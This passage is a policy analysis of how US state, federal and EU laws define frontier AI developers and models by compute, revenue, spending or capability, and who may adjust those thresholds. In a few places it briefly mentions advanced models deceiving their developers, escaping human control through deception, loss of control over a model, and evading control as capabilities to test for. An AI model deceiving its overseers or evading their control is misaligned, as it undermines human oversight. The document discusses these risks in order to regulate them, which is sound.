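SB 53 uses a company's revenue as the test instead of a model's cost. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford compliance staff and, very roughly, how many people use its products, but it is a poor guide to what the developer's models can do. Its main advantage is that outside auditors already check the figure for publicly listed companies.

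California legislators raised the revenue threshold for large frontier developers from $100 million to $500 million, which changed the paperwork required of mid-sized developers. Because SB 53 allows fines only against large frontier developers, the amendment also removed the threat of fines for a frontier developer with, say, $450 million in revenue.

When New York adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold in March 2026, it reduced what it required of well-funded labs with no customers. Under the June 2025 text, a lab that had spent $200 million on the computation for one frontier model was a large developer even if it had never sold anything. Under the amended law, the same lab is only a frontier developer and does not have the duties of the top tier.

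The $500 million figure next appeared in Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft defined large frontier developers by 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A lower tier required $50 million in revenue in the prior year. Developers with less revenue than that would not have had to produce transparency or incident reports, regardless of what models they had trained.

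### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should cover developers based on the kind of company they are, not the properties of a particular model. Ball worked on the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The argument rests partly on the weaknesses of training compute as a test, but much of it concerns dangers that no measurement of a single model would reveal.

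A company might guard a new training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, one of a company's models might be a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker model has some. A reviewer might find each acceptable alone and miss what they could do in combination. A company might also run hundreds of small models as a team, none of which took much compute to train.

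Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American law regulates medicines mostly one at a time. Developing a drug takes years, and once the pills have shipped, the manufacturer can do little that would make them more dangerous. For banks, the law relies more on rules for the whole institution, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They place AI services closer to banking. Developers and attackers keep finding new ways to change how a system behaves, and a flaw in one model can spread to others if the developer uses that model to build or monitor them.

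A company-based law would also avoid having to define a "new" model. A law that requires a report for each new model needs that definition, which is hard to write because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models. A company-based law could instead require regular reports on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of the company's systems, with an extra report whenever the company makes a big change.

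The paper's sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This research includes work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to or beyond those of a typical human. The statute has no compute or revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan present it as an illustration and mention variants that count only spending on compute or that combine spending with a compute threshold.

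Under this trigger, the law's duties would have applied to OpenAI's work on o1-mini, however little compute it took, because the company was spending billions of dollars a year.

The examples of theft, sabotage and combined models are good reasons to give developers company-wide duties, but weaker reasons to identify those developers by how much they earn or spend. SB 53 already imposes some company-wide duties, such as the anonymous channel for employees' warnings, on developers only if they first meet a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step.

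Their case for a money test depends on their expectation that the group of leading companies will change much more slowly than the models. They also think legislators without technical training can follow companies more easily. It is plausible that the leading companies will change slowly, but AI budgets have been growing so quickly that a fixed $1 billion threshold would probably cover more companies each year, including some well behind the leaders.

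### Small labs and creative accounting

A spending test misses a small lab that builds a dangerous model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips to train DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A test based on research spending would count that earlier work, so it would be harder to avoid than a test based on one model's training cost. But a lab that mostly copies published methods can skip much of the expensive research.

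Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the largest developers would no longer be enough. They think such rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose additional risks, such as sophisticated deception of their developers. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second company-based law might work if only a manageable number of firms had the dangerous models. Restrictions on using or possessing the models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily on defenses for critical infrastructure.

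How long a revenue or spending threshold stays useful depends on how quickly developers that spend less catch up. GLM-5.3 lagged only briefly behind the best closed models at hacking, which suggests the threshold may not stay useful for long.

The other common objection is that spending depends on a company's accounting. A developer could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. They mention "veil piercing", in which a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners, and the tests that labor and banking law use to treat related companies as one. They also point out that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious.

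This reply deals with false separations between companies, but not with how a single company classifies its own spending. A developer has to decide whether to count the pay of an engineer who works on both research and customer support as a research expense, and whether to treat a data center as a cost of training or of serving customers. It can defend more than one answer in good faith.

### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

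Obernolte and Trahan revised the financial tests when they turned part of their discussion draft into a bill in July 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the revenue condition from the lowest tier, so any company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one, has some duties. The two higher tiers have spending tests as well as revenue tests. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one cosponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, explaining the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

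The bill deals with part of the accounting problem by counting AI spending regardless of how a company records it. Suppose a lab buys $1.2 billion of chips to train its models. It might record the cost as $200 million a year for six years, so a test based on reported expenses would count only $200 million in the first year. The bill appears to count the whole $1.2 billion when the lab pays for the chips, which would put the lab over the $1 billion threshold.

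Spending must also be "attributable" to AI development, but the bill gives no method for dividing a shared cost. If the lab used the chips half the time to answer customers' questions, it could argue that only $600 million counted. The bill also doesn't specify whether the shares a lab gives its researchers count as an amount it has paid, or how to value computing credits from an investor. Shares and credits can be a large part of an AI company's costs.

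Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the total. A frontier developer that had spent $960 million over three years could therefore cross the threshold by spending another $50 million on protecting its models from theft. This gives the developer a reason to limit such spending, which is awkward for a safety law, though the incentive is probably weak for a company of that size. Excluding these costs would instead give developers a reason to label ordinary engineering as safety work.

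Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using spending to decide whether the law covers a company, while the bill uses it only to sort companies that have already passed 10^26 operations in training a model. Under the bill, a developer that spent $10 billion on AI but kept every model below that threshold would have no duties. Even a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a future equivalent of o1-mini could fall outside the framework even if its developer were in one of the upper tiers.

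The choice between revenue and spending also affects ordinary companies that adopt AI. Suppose a retailer with $20 billion in annual sales spends $300 million on AI over three years and trains one frontier model. California would treat it as a large frontier developer because of its sales, while the July bill would put it in the lowest tier because of its modest AI spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. That clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53. The retailer would then have no duty to publish a safety framework under either law.

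That result depends on the ban on state rules, which Trahan has since dropped. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that her revised bill and its two main rivals would all leave stronger state laws in place. California could therefore keep applying its revenue test to the retailer, whatever Congress decided about a research spending test.

### Whose money counts

Under SB 53's affiliate rule, Google DeepMind would count as a large frontier developer even if it had no customers, because its parent, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The July FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' AI spending as well as their revenue. If a frontier developer and two sister companies each spent $400 million on AI over three years, their total would be $1.2 billion.

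Both laws make affiliation depend on control, which neither defines. In American securities rules, control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, a contract or other means. An investor with 30 percent of the votes might have that power in a company with thousands of small shareholders but lack it in one where a founder holds the rest. For a lab with several big investors, whether one of them has control could decide which tier the lab belongs to.

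The July bill in the U.S. House also seems to contain a drafting error. Its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", while SB 53 and the securities rules also include companies that control a developer directly.

A manufacturer with $30 billion in revenue might directly own a lab that has no sales and spends $2 billion on AI over three years. On a literal reading, the manufacturer is not the lab's affiliate because no other company stands between them. The lab therefore stays in the lowest tier, since it has no revenue. If the manufacturer owned the lab through a holding company, the manufacturer's revenue would count and the lab would move up to the large tier. The sponsors can hardly have intended this, and a court might well read direct control into the definition. Adding the words "directly or" would remove the doubt.

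### Labs with no sales

Affiliate rules do not help with an independent lab funded by investors. Critics of revenue tests usually cite Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. At its founding, the company announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligent AI and that it would do nothing else until then. It has raised more than $3 billion, enough to pay for a training run well above 10^26 operations. The critics had no evidence that it had done such a run, but they argued that under the June 2026 discussion draft it would not have had to tell anyone about one, because both tiers included a revenue condition.

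SB 53 leaves a smaller gap because its lower tier has no revenue condition. A lab that trains a frontier model but has no sales must still report critical incidents, though it is exempt from the top tier's duties and the fines.

After the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, commentators described the gap as fixed, and they were right about the lowest tier, which no longer had a revenue condition. A lab like Safe Superintelligence would have to report a critical incident, such as a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Unlike in California, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to report.

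The upper tiers still depend on revenue. To be a large frontier developer under the July text, a company must both have had gross revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the preceding 36 months. A lab with no revenue therefore stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $5 billion. The revenue condition is easy to overlook in the sponsors' summary, which describes the upper tiers as based on spending and joins the two amounts with the word "plus".

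The duties that begin at the large tier are those most relevant to a lab that keeps its models to itself:

- A large developer publishes and follows a safety framework, which must cover how it decides whether to use a model internally.
- An independent auditor checks every year whether the developer has followed it.
- The developer reports at least every three months, unless it agrees another schedule with the Department of Commerce, on catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models.
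- It registers with the department and, if it is privately held, names everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

The transparency report required of the lowest tier does little to make up for this. As in California, a lab that never releases a model does not have to produce one. If the lab did release a model, the report would have to include any risk assessments conducted under the company's safety framework, but a company in the lowest tier does not have to have one.

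The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer has no sales. Licensed outside assessors would have to refer such cases to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers would have to hire an assessor. For a lab in the lowest tier, the government would learn of the danger mainly from the lab's own incident reports and from public tips.

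Fifty million dollars over 36 months is about $1.4 million a month, so a single large contract could bring a lab into the large tier. Interest might do the same, since a lab with $3 billion in the bank at 4 percent would earn $120 million a year. It is unclear whether interest counts, because the bill does not define "gross revenues". Companies' accounts usually list interest separately from revenue, while the tax rules on gross receipts generally include it. A lab that wanted to avoid the large tier would prefer the reading that excludes interest.

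The lab also controls when it starts earning revenue. By putting off its first product, it could postpone the audit and the reports on internal use for as long as investors would fund it without revenue. Some companies will delay for reasons unrelated to the law, which would postpone oversight in the same way.

The purpose of the revenue condition is unclear, and the sponsors' summary gives no reason for it. Revenue thresholds usually exempt companies that cannot afford to comply, but a lab that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. The condition may benefit nonprofit and publicly funded research groups, which could spend heavily with little sales revenue, though legislators could exempt those groups explicitly.

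Legislators could close the gap by deleting the revenue condition. They could also change "both" to "either", similar to Anthropic's proposal for a test that either revenue or spending would satisfy, but that change would also cover frontier developers whose sales and spending are both modest. The official in charge of the law could not make either change by regulation, because the July text allows the official only to raise the amounts.

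Trahan's revised bill may have addressed this problem. She released a summary on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals but do not cover its financial tests. The July wording may have changed, and it is unclear whether a lab with no revenue would remain in the lowest tier.

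### Calendar years and rolling periods

The period over which a law measures money matters most for fast-growing companies. California changes a developer's tier only on January 1, while the July FRONTIER Act recalculates its 36-month totals on the first day of every month.

Suppose a lab opens in January 2026, with all the rules already in force, and begins training a frontier model the same year. It spends $20 million a month on AI in 2026, $50 million a month in 2027 and $100 million a month in 2028. It starts selling its model in July 2027, earning $10 million that month and $10 million more in each month that follows.

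| Year | AI spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $240 million | None |
| 2027 | $600 million | $210 million |
| 2028 | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

In California, the lab's 2027 revenue is too low for it to count as a large developer in 2028. Its 2028 revenue is three times the threshold, but that makes it a large developer only from January 1, 2029, by which time it is earning around $180 million a month.

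The lab's total spending reaches $1.04 billion at the end of February 2028, when its total revenue is $360 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it enters the large tier on March 1, 2028, ten months earlier than in California, and has 90 days to publish its safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover it from January 1, 2028, because the lab plans to spend more than $1 billion that year.

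If the lab never sold its model, its spending would be the same, but California and the FRONTIER Act would keep it in their lowest tiers indefinitely. Only the sample statute would treat it differently from a much poorer lab.

A three-year total also covers developers that spend steadily but stay below an annual threshold. A frontier developer that spends $340 million a year on AI passes the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold after three years, provided it has the necessary revenue, but stays well below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in a single year.

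The longer period also delays a developer's exit from a tier. Suppose another frontier developer spends $100 million a month throughout 2026, then stops developing AI but continues to earn money from its model. Under the sample statute, its coverage ends on January 1, 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, it remains a large developer until April 1, 2029, when the first three months of 2026 have dropped out of the calculation and its total has fallen to $900 million. The extra 15 months of audits seem reasonable if customers are still using the model in 2028, but the developer would have to pay for them even if it had withdrawn the model.

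## Capability tests and the power to move the line

Compute and money are proxies for what a model can do. Legislators can instead write the dangerous ability into the definition. Such a definition does not go out of date when training methods improve, because a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent meets it whether training took 10^26 operations or 10^23. But applying it requires measuring the ability, which a developer usually cannot do until it has trained the model.

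### Definitions that name an ability

The threshold of 10^26 operations, for which Biden's Executive Order 14110 is best known, was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce translated the order's main definition into technical conditions. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an Institute for Law & AI paper from shortly after the SB 1047 veto, reproduces that definition, which described a "dual-use foundation model" largely by its abilities. The model had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it would. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if safeguards made it refuse to use them.

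An early version of SB 1047, passed by the California Senate in May 2024, used a test of general performance rather than particular dangers. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second criterion would have covered efficient models that stayed below the compute threshold.

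The capability test would have been hard to apply. The first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A developer in 2024 would therefore have had to compare its model with one that did not exist, presumably by extrapolating from smaller models. The fixed reference year would also have widened the law's coverage over time, as performance that was exceptional in 2024 became ordinary. The Assembly replaced the capability test with the $100 million cost condition, so a model had to meet both the compute threshold and the cost condition to be covered, instead of either the compute threshold or the capability test.

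### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act judges a model's capabilities against those of other current models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

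This comparison keeps the category small, but a model can fall outside it without being any safer. Suppose the leading models of 2027 can break into a poorly defended hospital network, and the leading models of 2029 can do much more. A new model in 2029 that only equals the 2027 leaders would not count as having high-impact capabilities, though it would be as dangerous to the hospital as they were. To cover it, the Commission would have to designate it on other grounds.

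Once training passes 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company that decides on a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists.

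The duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. A developer whose model matched the leading models after only 8 × 10^24 operations would also have to notify the Commission. Because its compute would be below the threshold for the presumption, the developer would need test results to know that the duty applied.

A provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can try to rebut the classification by submitting arguments with its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The Center for Data Innovation describes this as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That is the most natural argument, especially for a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient design and got a mediocre model.

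The argument is harder to win for a provider that notifies the Commission when it plans the training run, because it has no finished model to test and can offer only predictions or results from smaller versions. Article 52 does not specify whether the provider can add evidence later, sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and does not suspend the heavier duties in the meantime. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

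The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the act. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute used, the model's results on benchmarks, and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, could therefore enter the tier if the Commission found enough evidence under these criteria.

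Six months after a model is designated, a provider with detailed new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 contains no similar procedure for a model that entered the tier through the compute presumption and has since fallen far behind its competitors.

The threshold determines who has to produce the evidence. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute must persuade the Commission if it wants to leave the tier. For models below the threshold, the Commission has to find out that a model is unusually capable and justify a designation, unless the provider comes forward. This division of work is sensible when developers know much more about their models than officials do, but it makes the Commission's ability to investigate very important for capable models trained with less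 compute.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. A provider that failed to notify before that date faced little immediate risk of a penalty.

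Three weeks later, on August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, which could help it learn about a model that nobody had notified it of.

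*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The scientific panel whose alerts can lead to a designation had a chair and vice-chair. There is little serious doubt that both companies belong in the systemic-risk tier, so the questioning is weak evidence of how the Commission would handle a disputed rebuttal or a cheap model from a little-known company.

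### The Secure AI Act and Executive Order 14409

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a federal bill that would define frontier models by their abilities, with no compute threshold. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, the bill would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests for applying this standard and reassess them periodically.

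The definition also covers systems that combine several models, which would help address Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about models that are dangerous only in combination.

The words "could be modified" are harder to apply. Executive Order 14110 covered only models that someone could "easily" modify to be dangerous, but the phrase King & Spalding quote from Warner's bill has no such limit. Almost any general-purpose model could acquire a dangerous skill with enough further training, so the definition, read literally, might cover nearly all of them. The NIST board would have to decide how much modification its tests should assume.

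A provider of a covered model would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its parameters and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The provider would also enter the model in a public registry. The NSA could offer guidance but could not block the release. Failing to provide access could cost the provider at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the NSA's guidance. The Attorney General would first have to give the provider notice and seven days to comply.

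The bill's definition would cover a dangerous model whatever its developer's revenue, but the duty to give the NSA access begins with a planned release. A lab that used such a model only internally would apparently not have to give access. A capability test can therefore identify the right models and still leave some of their developers with few obligations.

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in June 2026, addresses similar issues through voluntary arrangements. It invites developers to submit "covered" frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Since no company has to take part, a developer that wrongly decides its model is not covered breaks no rule. Officials can therefore define the category fairly loosely and settle doubtful cases by talking to the company. Warner's bill could not use such a loose definition, because a company facing daily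 fines needs to know in advance whether it is covered.

### Testing to find out whether to test

A law that defines covered models by their capability can become circular. If it requires developers to test dangerous models, a developer has to test its model to learn whether the law requires testing.

A small company that trains a coding model with 5 × 10^23 operations would have to test the model's skill at hacking, its knowledge of biology and perhaps its ability to evade control to be sure that it falls outside a definition like Warner's. Those tests require experts whom a small company may not employ, and a poor test might miss an ability that the model has. If the company runs no tests, it might break the law without knowing it. But it would also have more of an excuse than a competitor that tested its model, because it would not have created evidence that it knew about a danger.

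A low compute threshold can solve most of this problem. If only models trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations had to undergo a dangerous-capability test, the small coding company would be exempt after a simple calculation. A company above that number would have to run the test, and the results would determine whether it had any further obligations. The threshold can be low because a company wrongly included would only have to complete one round of testing. The threshold would still miss a dangerous model trained with very little compute.

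A duty to notify requires even less of the developer. In the EU, a provider must report that it plans to exceed 10^25 operations, and the law classifies the model before anyone has tested it. The provider can then use test results to contest the classification. This works well for models above the threshold, but the circularity remains for those below it, because a provider must notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities and may need to test the model to find out.

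Another possible answer appears in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to reach a certain performance. Under that wording, a court could judge a developer by what it should have known. Evidence might include the model's compute, its scores on ordinary benchmarks and what similar models could do. A developer could not avoid coverage by declining to test its model. But it would be less certain whether the law applied, and two reasonable developers might reach different conclusions about the same model.

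Government could also do the testing. Warner's board would write the evaluations, and the Commission can evaluate models itself. But officials can test a model before its release only if they know about it and have access, which again requires some earlier duty on the developer. Warner's bill offers some protection for honest mistakes by giving a developer seven days after a warning to provide access, but the model might already be on the market by then.

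*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also discusses a definition based on whether regulators are already familiar with a model. The Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law on chemicals, applies special rules to "new" substances, meaning those missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. A similar AI law might cover any model substantially more capable than those officials had already examined, then lift some duties once officials understood it. A company could quickly check whether a chemical is on a list, but deciding whether a model is more capable than everything on a list would still take tests or a proxy such as compute.

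Capability tests are better suited to decisions about release than to duties that begin during training. Protecting a model from theft, for example, matters during training, before anyone can measure the finished model's abilities. To make a duty begin that early, legislators have to base it on something the developer already knows, such as the planned compute or budget.

### Who may change a threshold

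If legislators keep a numerical test, they can let someone adjust it as technology changes. The laws and bills differ on who can adjust the number and in which direction.

| Law or bill | Who can change the test | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California's Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Compute thresholds, but not the cost conditions |
| SB 53 | Only the Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Any part of the definitions |
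| FRONTIER Act of July 2026 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Compute, revenue and spending amounts, upward only |
| Secure AI Act | The NIST-based board | The tests used to apply the definition |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The 10^25 threshold in either direction, the benchmarks, and the Annex XIII criteria |

California's legislators first gave the Attorney General power to update SB 53's definition of a large developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained at the time that this was meant to help the law keep up with the technology. Legislators then replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

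The instructions to the California Department of Technology favor keeping the law focused on the most advanced developers. The statute, which the department reproduces, directs it to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier" and to "well-resourced" large developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, interprets the yearly review as a safeguard against the law covering more developers as cheaper computing and rising investment bring them over a fixed threshold. On that reading, the department would mainly recommend higher thresholds.

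The department must also favor definitions that are simple, verifiable and usable before training. This makes a capability test harder to recommend, because capability is hard to define simply and hard to measure before a model is trained. However, outsiders can sometimes test a released model more easily than they can count the operations used to train it.

The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the state act's purposes. If Congress adopted the July version of the FRONTIER Act and a federal official later raised the compute threshold to 10^27, the department might have to recommend the same increase for California, though the Legislature could reject it.

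The department's first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, and the California Agency Reports register does not yet list a report. A bill adopting them in 2027 would normally take effect at the start of 2028, so even if the legislature acted promptly, the changes would take about a year to become law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

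California's government is meanwhile considering much heavier duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals in November for mandatory standards, independent testing, and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The proposals came from the Government Operations Agency and are separate from the Department of Technology's review of the definitions. The announcement says the standards would apply to "all AI companies", a far larger group than SB 53's frontier developers. If legislators take that phrase literally, many companies that never had to count their training compute would need to comply. If they keep the current definitions, a developer efficient enough to stay below 10^26 operations would also be exempt from the stronger rules.

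Article 51 lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act. This is a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period they can extend by three more. The Commission is supposed to consider algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, so that the thresholds reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and revise the designation criteria, which matters if compute stops being a good guide to capability, because adjusting the 10^25 threshold would then not be enough.

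### Limits on delegation in the United States

Congress can give an agency similar powers, but it now has to write them more explicitly. Until 2024, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, and give an agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

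*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses a dispute over electric motors to show how *Loper Bright* changed judicial review of agency definitions. Congress had set rules for "small electric motors" without settling exactly how powerful they could be. In 2010, the Department of Energy issued a definition that included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. After *Loper Bright*, a court would choose the better interpretation itself unless it found that Congress had left the choice to the department.

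The same problem could arise over training compute. Suppose the FRONTIER Act, the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, became law and Commerce issued a rule that counted the operations used to generate synthetic training data. The bill's rulemaking section lets the Under Secretary define a substantial modification and raise the thresholds, but it gives no general authority over how developers count operations. A developer just below 10^26 operations could challenge the rule, and a court would not have to defer to the agency's technical judgment.

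*Loper Bright* leaves explicit delegations in place. If Congress directs an agency to define "frontier model", a court will mainly check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave adequate reasons. But Congress has to anticipate which changes the agency will need to make. An agency empowered to adjust a compute threshold might be unable to switch to a capability test, even if a breakthrough had made compute a poor guide. The Center for Data Innovation proposes a broader delegation that would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly.

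Two constitutional doctrines limit how broad such an assignment can be. The first, the nondelegation doctrine, requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this rule in only two cases, both in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter version in a 2019 dissent, but the Court kept the traditional test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A statute that named the dangers and specified the evidence the agency must consider would very likely pass.

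The major questions doctrine is a more realistic obstacle. The doctrine, which a Supreme Court majority opinion first named in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. An agency would invite a challenge if it brought thousands of software companies under a safety law by using a vague power to "update" a definition. Congress could reduce that risk by stating the limits of the power in the statute.

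Even an agency with validly delegated power to move the line may be slow to use it. The agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. This can take several months to several years, and White House review of important rules can add several more months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also set a shorter procedure by statute.

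In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Although officials could change the number, the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

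These federal doctrines do not govern how California's Legislature delegates power to state agencies. The Legislature's decision to keep control of SB 53's definitions was a political choice.

### A power that only raises thresholds

The July FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them below the numbers set in the statute. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. If the evidence showed that a statutory threshold was too high, the Under Secretary could only ask Congress to change it.

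Congress might prefer this arrangement because an agency could not expand its own authority, and a company below the thresholds would know that only a new statute could bring it under the law. The agency could also use the power to remove developers from the law as cheaper computing brought more of them over 10^26 operations. Congress can raise thresholds itself, as it did for large banks in 2018, but often takes years to do so.

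The Under Secretary cannot lower the compute threshold, which conflicts with the goal set in the same section. Each threshold should cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^26 operations more capable, so they are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold meant to capture dangerous models.

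Suppose a dangerous hacking ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train in January 2027. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could produce the same ability with 5 × 10^25 operations by January 2028. That is below the bill's threshold of 10^26, so the developer would have no obligations under the bill. If the compute needed only halves each year, it stays above the threshold until sometime in 2029.

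Raising the threshold would let a developer escape coverage sooner. If the Under Secretary had raised it to 3 × 10^26 operations by January 2028, a developer could escape then even at the slower rate, because the ability would take 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The increase might have seemed reasonable when the Under Secretary approved it, if most models between the old and new thresholds were harmless.

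It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse such a mistake, though one added sentence in the bill could settle the question. Agencies can ordinarily repeal their own rules, and repealing an increase would restore the 10^26 operations that Congress chose. A developer could answer that the bill authorizes only increases, and that returning from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 is a decrease. The argument for repeal seems stronger, since the restored number would come from the statute itself, but after *Loper Bright* a court would decide without deferring to Commerce.

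The bill also delays any change to the thresholds for at least 180 days after the final rule. Such a delay usually gives newly covered companies time to prepare, but these thresholds can only rise, which would bring in no new companies. The delay would only make developers that the official had decided to release keep complying during that time. The delay would be more useful if the thresholds could also fall.

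At the faster rate of progress, the threshold would have to drop below 5 × 10^25 by January 2028, and below 5 × 10^24 a year later, to keep covering models with the hacking ability. Each reduction would also cover many more developers, as well as older or less efficient models that lack the ability. The Under Secretary would probably do better with authority to designate a particular model below 10^26 after testing it, as the European Commission can, than with authority to move the threshold for everyone.

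## Duties assigned by role: developer, deployer and computing provider

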